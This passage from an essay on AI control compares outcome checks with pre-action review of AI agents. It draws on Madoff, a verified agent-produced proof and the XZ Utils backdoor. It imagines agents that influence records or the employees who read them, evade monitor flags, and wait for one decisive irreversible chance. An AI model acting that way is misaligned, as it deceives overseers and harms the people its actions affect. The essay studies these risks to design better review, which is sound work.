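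However, an overseer can check outcomes independently without outwitting the agent. An SEC examiner did not need to understand options trading as well as Madoff did to ask the depository how many shares he held, and Madoff's skill would not have changed the answer. Such a check is reliable only if the agent cannot influence the record, which depends on its permissions as well as its intelligence.

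In an extreme example from mathematics, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. They produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all. Nobody had to, because a computer program could verify the finished proof. The people in charge could therefore trust the result without following the agents' work or being better at mathematics than the agents.

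But a verified proof doesn't show what else 10,000 agents did in those 88 hours, nor does a correct bank balance show what else happened. Outcome checks work best where the desired result is precise and harm would show up in something the overseer measures. Much valuable work, such as advising a manager or choosing which research to pursue, has no result that anyone can verify as clearly. An agent might also influence the people who interpret the results. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a sample safety argument for an AI system with British guidance on insiders, and calls it surprising that the argument did not consider whether the AI might have a malign influence on employees.

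The reply is weakest when the harm becomes irreversible before anyone can measure it. A bank can often recover a wrong payment it discovers the next morning, but nobody can make a secret private again once it is public. Bunn and Sagan make the same point about nuclear material, which could be anywhere once it has left the site. The prospect of being caught later is at least a deterrent to a human thief. If punishment does not deter an agent, an outcome check that comes a day late can prevent only the next attempt, however accurate the check is.

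A clean record offers little protection here. Jia Tan's two years of useful work on XZ Utils looked the same as an honest volunteer's, and an agent that waited for one decisive opportunity would pass every outcome check until then. Irreversible actions therefore need review before they happen, but reviewers then face the original problem of judging a single step that may look innocent. If the agent can avoid raising alarms, people have to review every irreversible action, not just those the monitor flags. If 0.5% of the million daily actions are irreversible, reviewing all 5,000 would take 1,250 hours a day.

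The practical answer is to reduce the number of irreversible actions. A company can hold large payments for a day, keep deleted files for a month, and give agents access to secrets only when a task requires it. For the same reason, the United States has pressed other countries to ship bomb-grade material in forms that a thief would have to process chemically before using. If a company cut its irreversible actions from 5,000 a day to 200, people could review all of them with 50 hours of work a day. Reviewers might still approve a harmful action if a capable agent gave a convincing reason for it, but they would have time to check that reason against a source the agent does not control.
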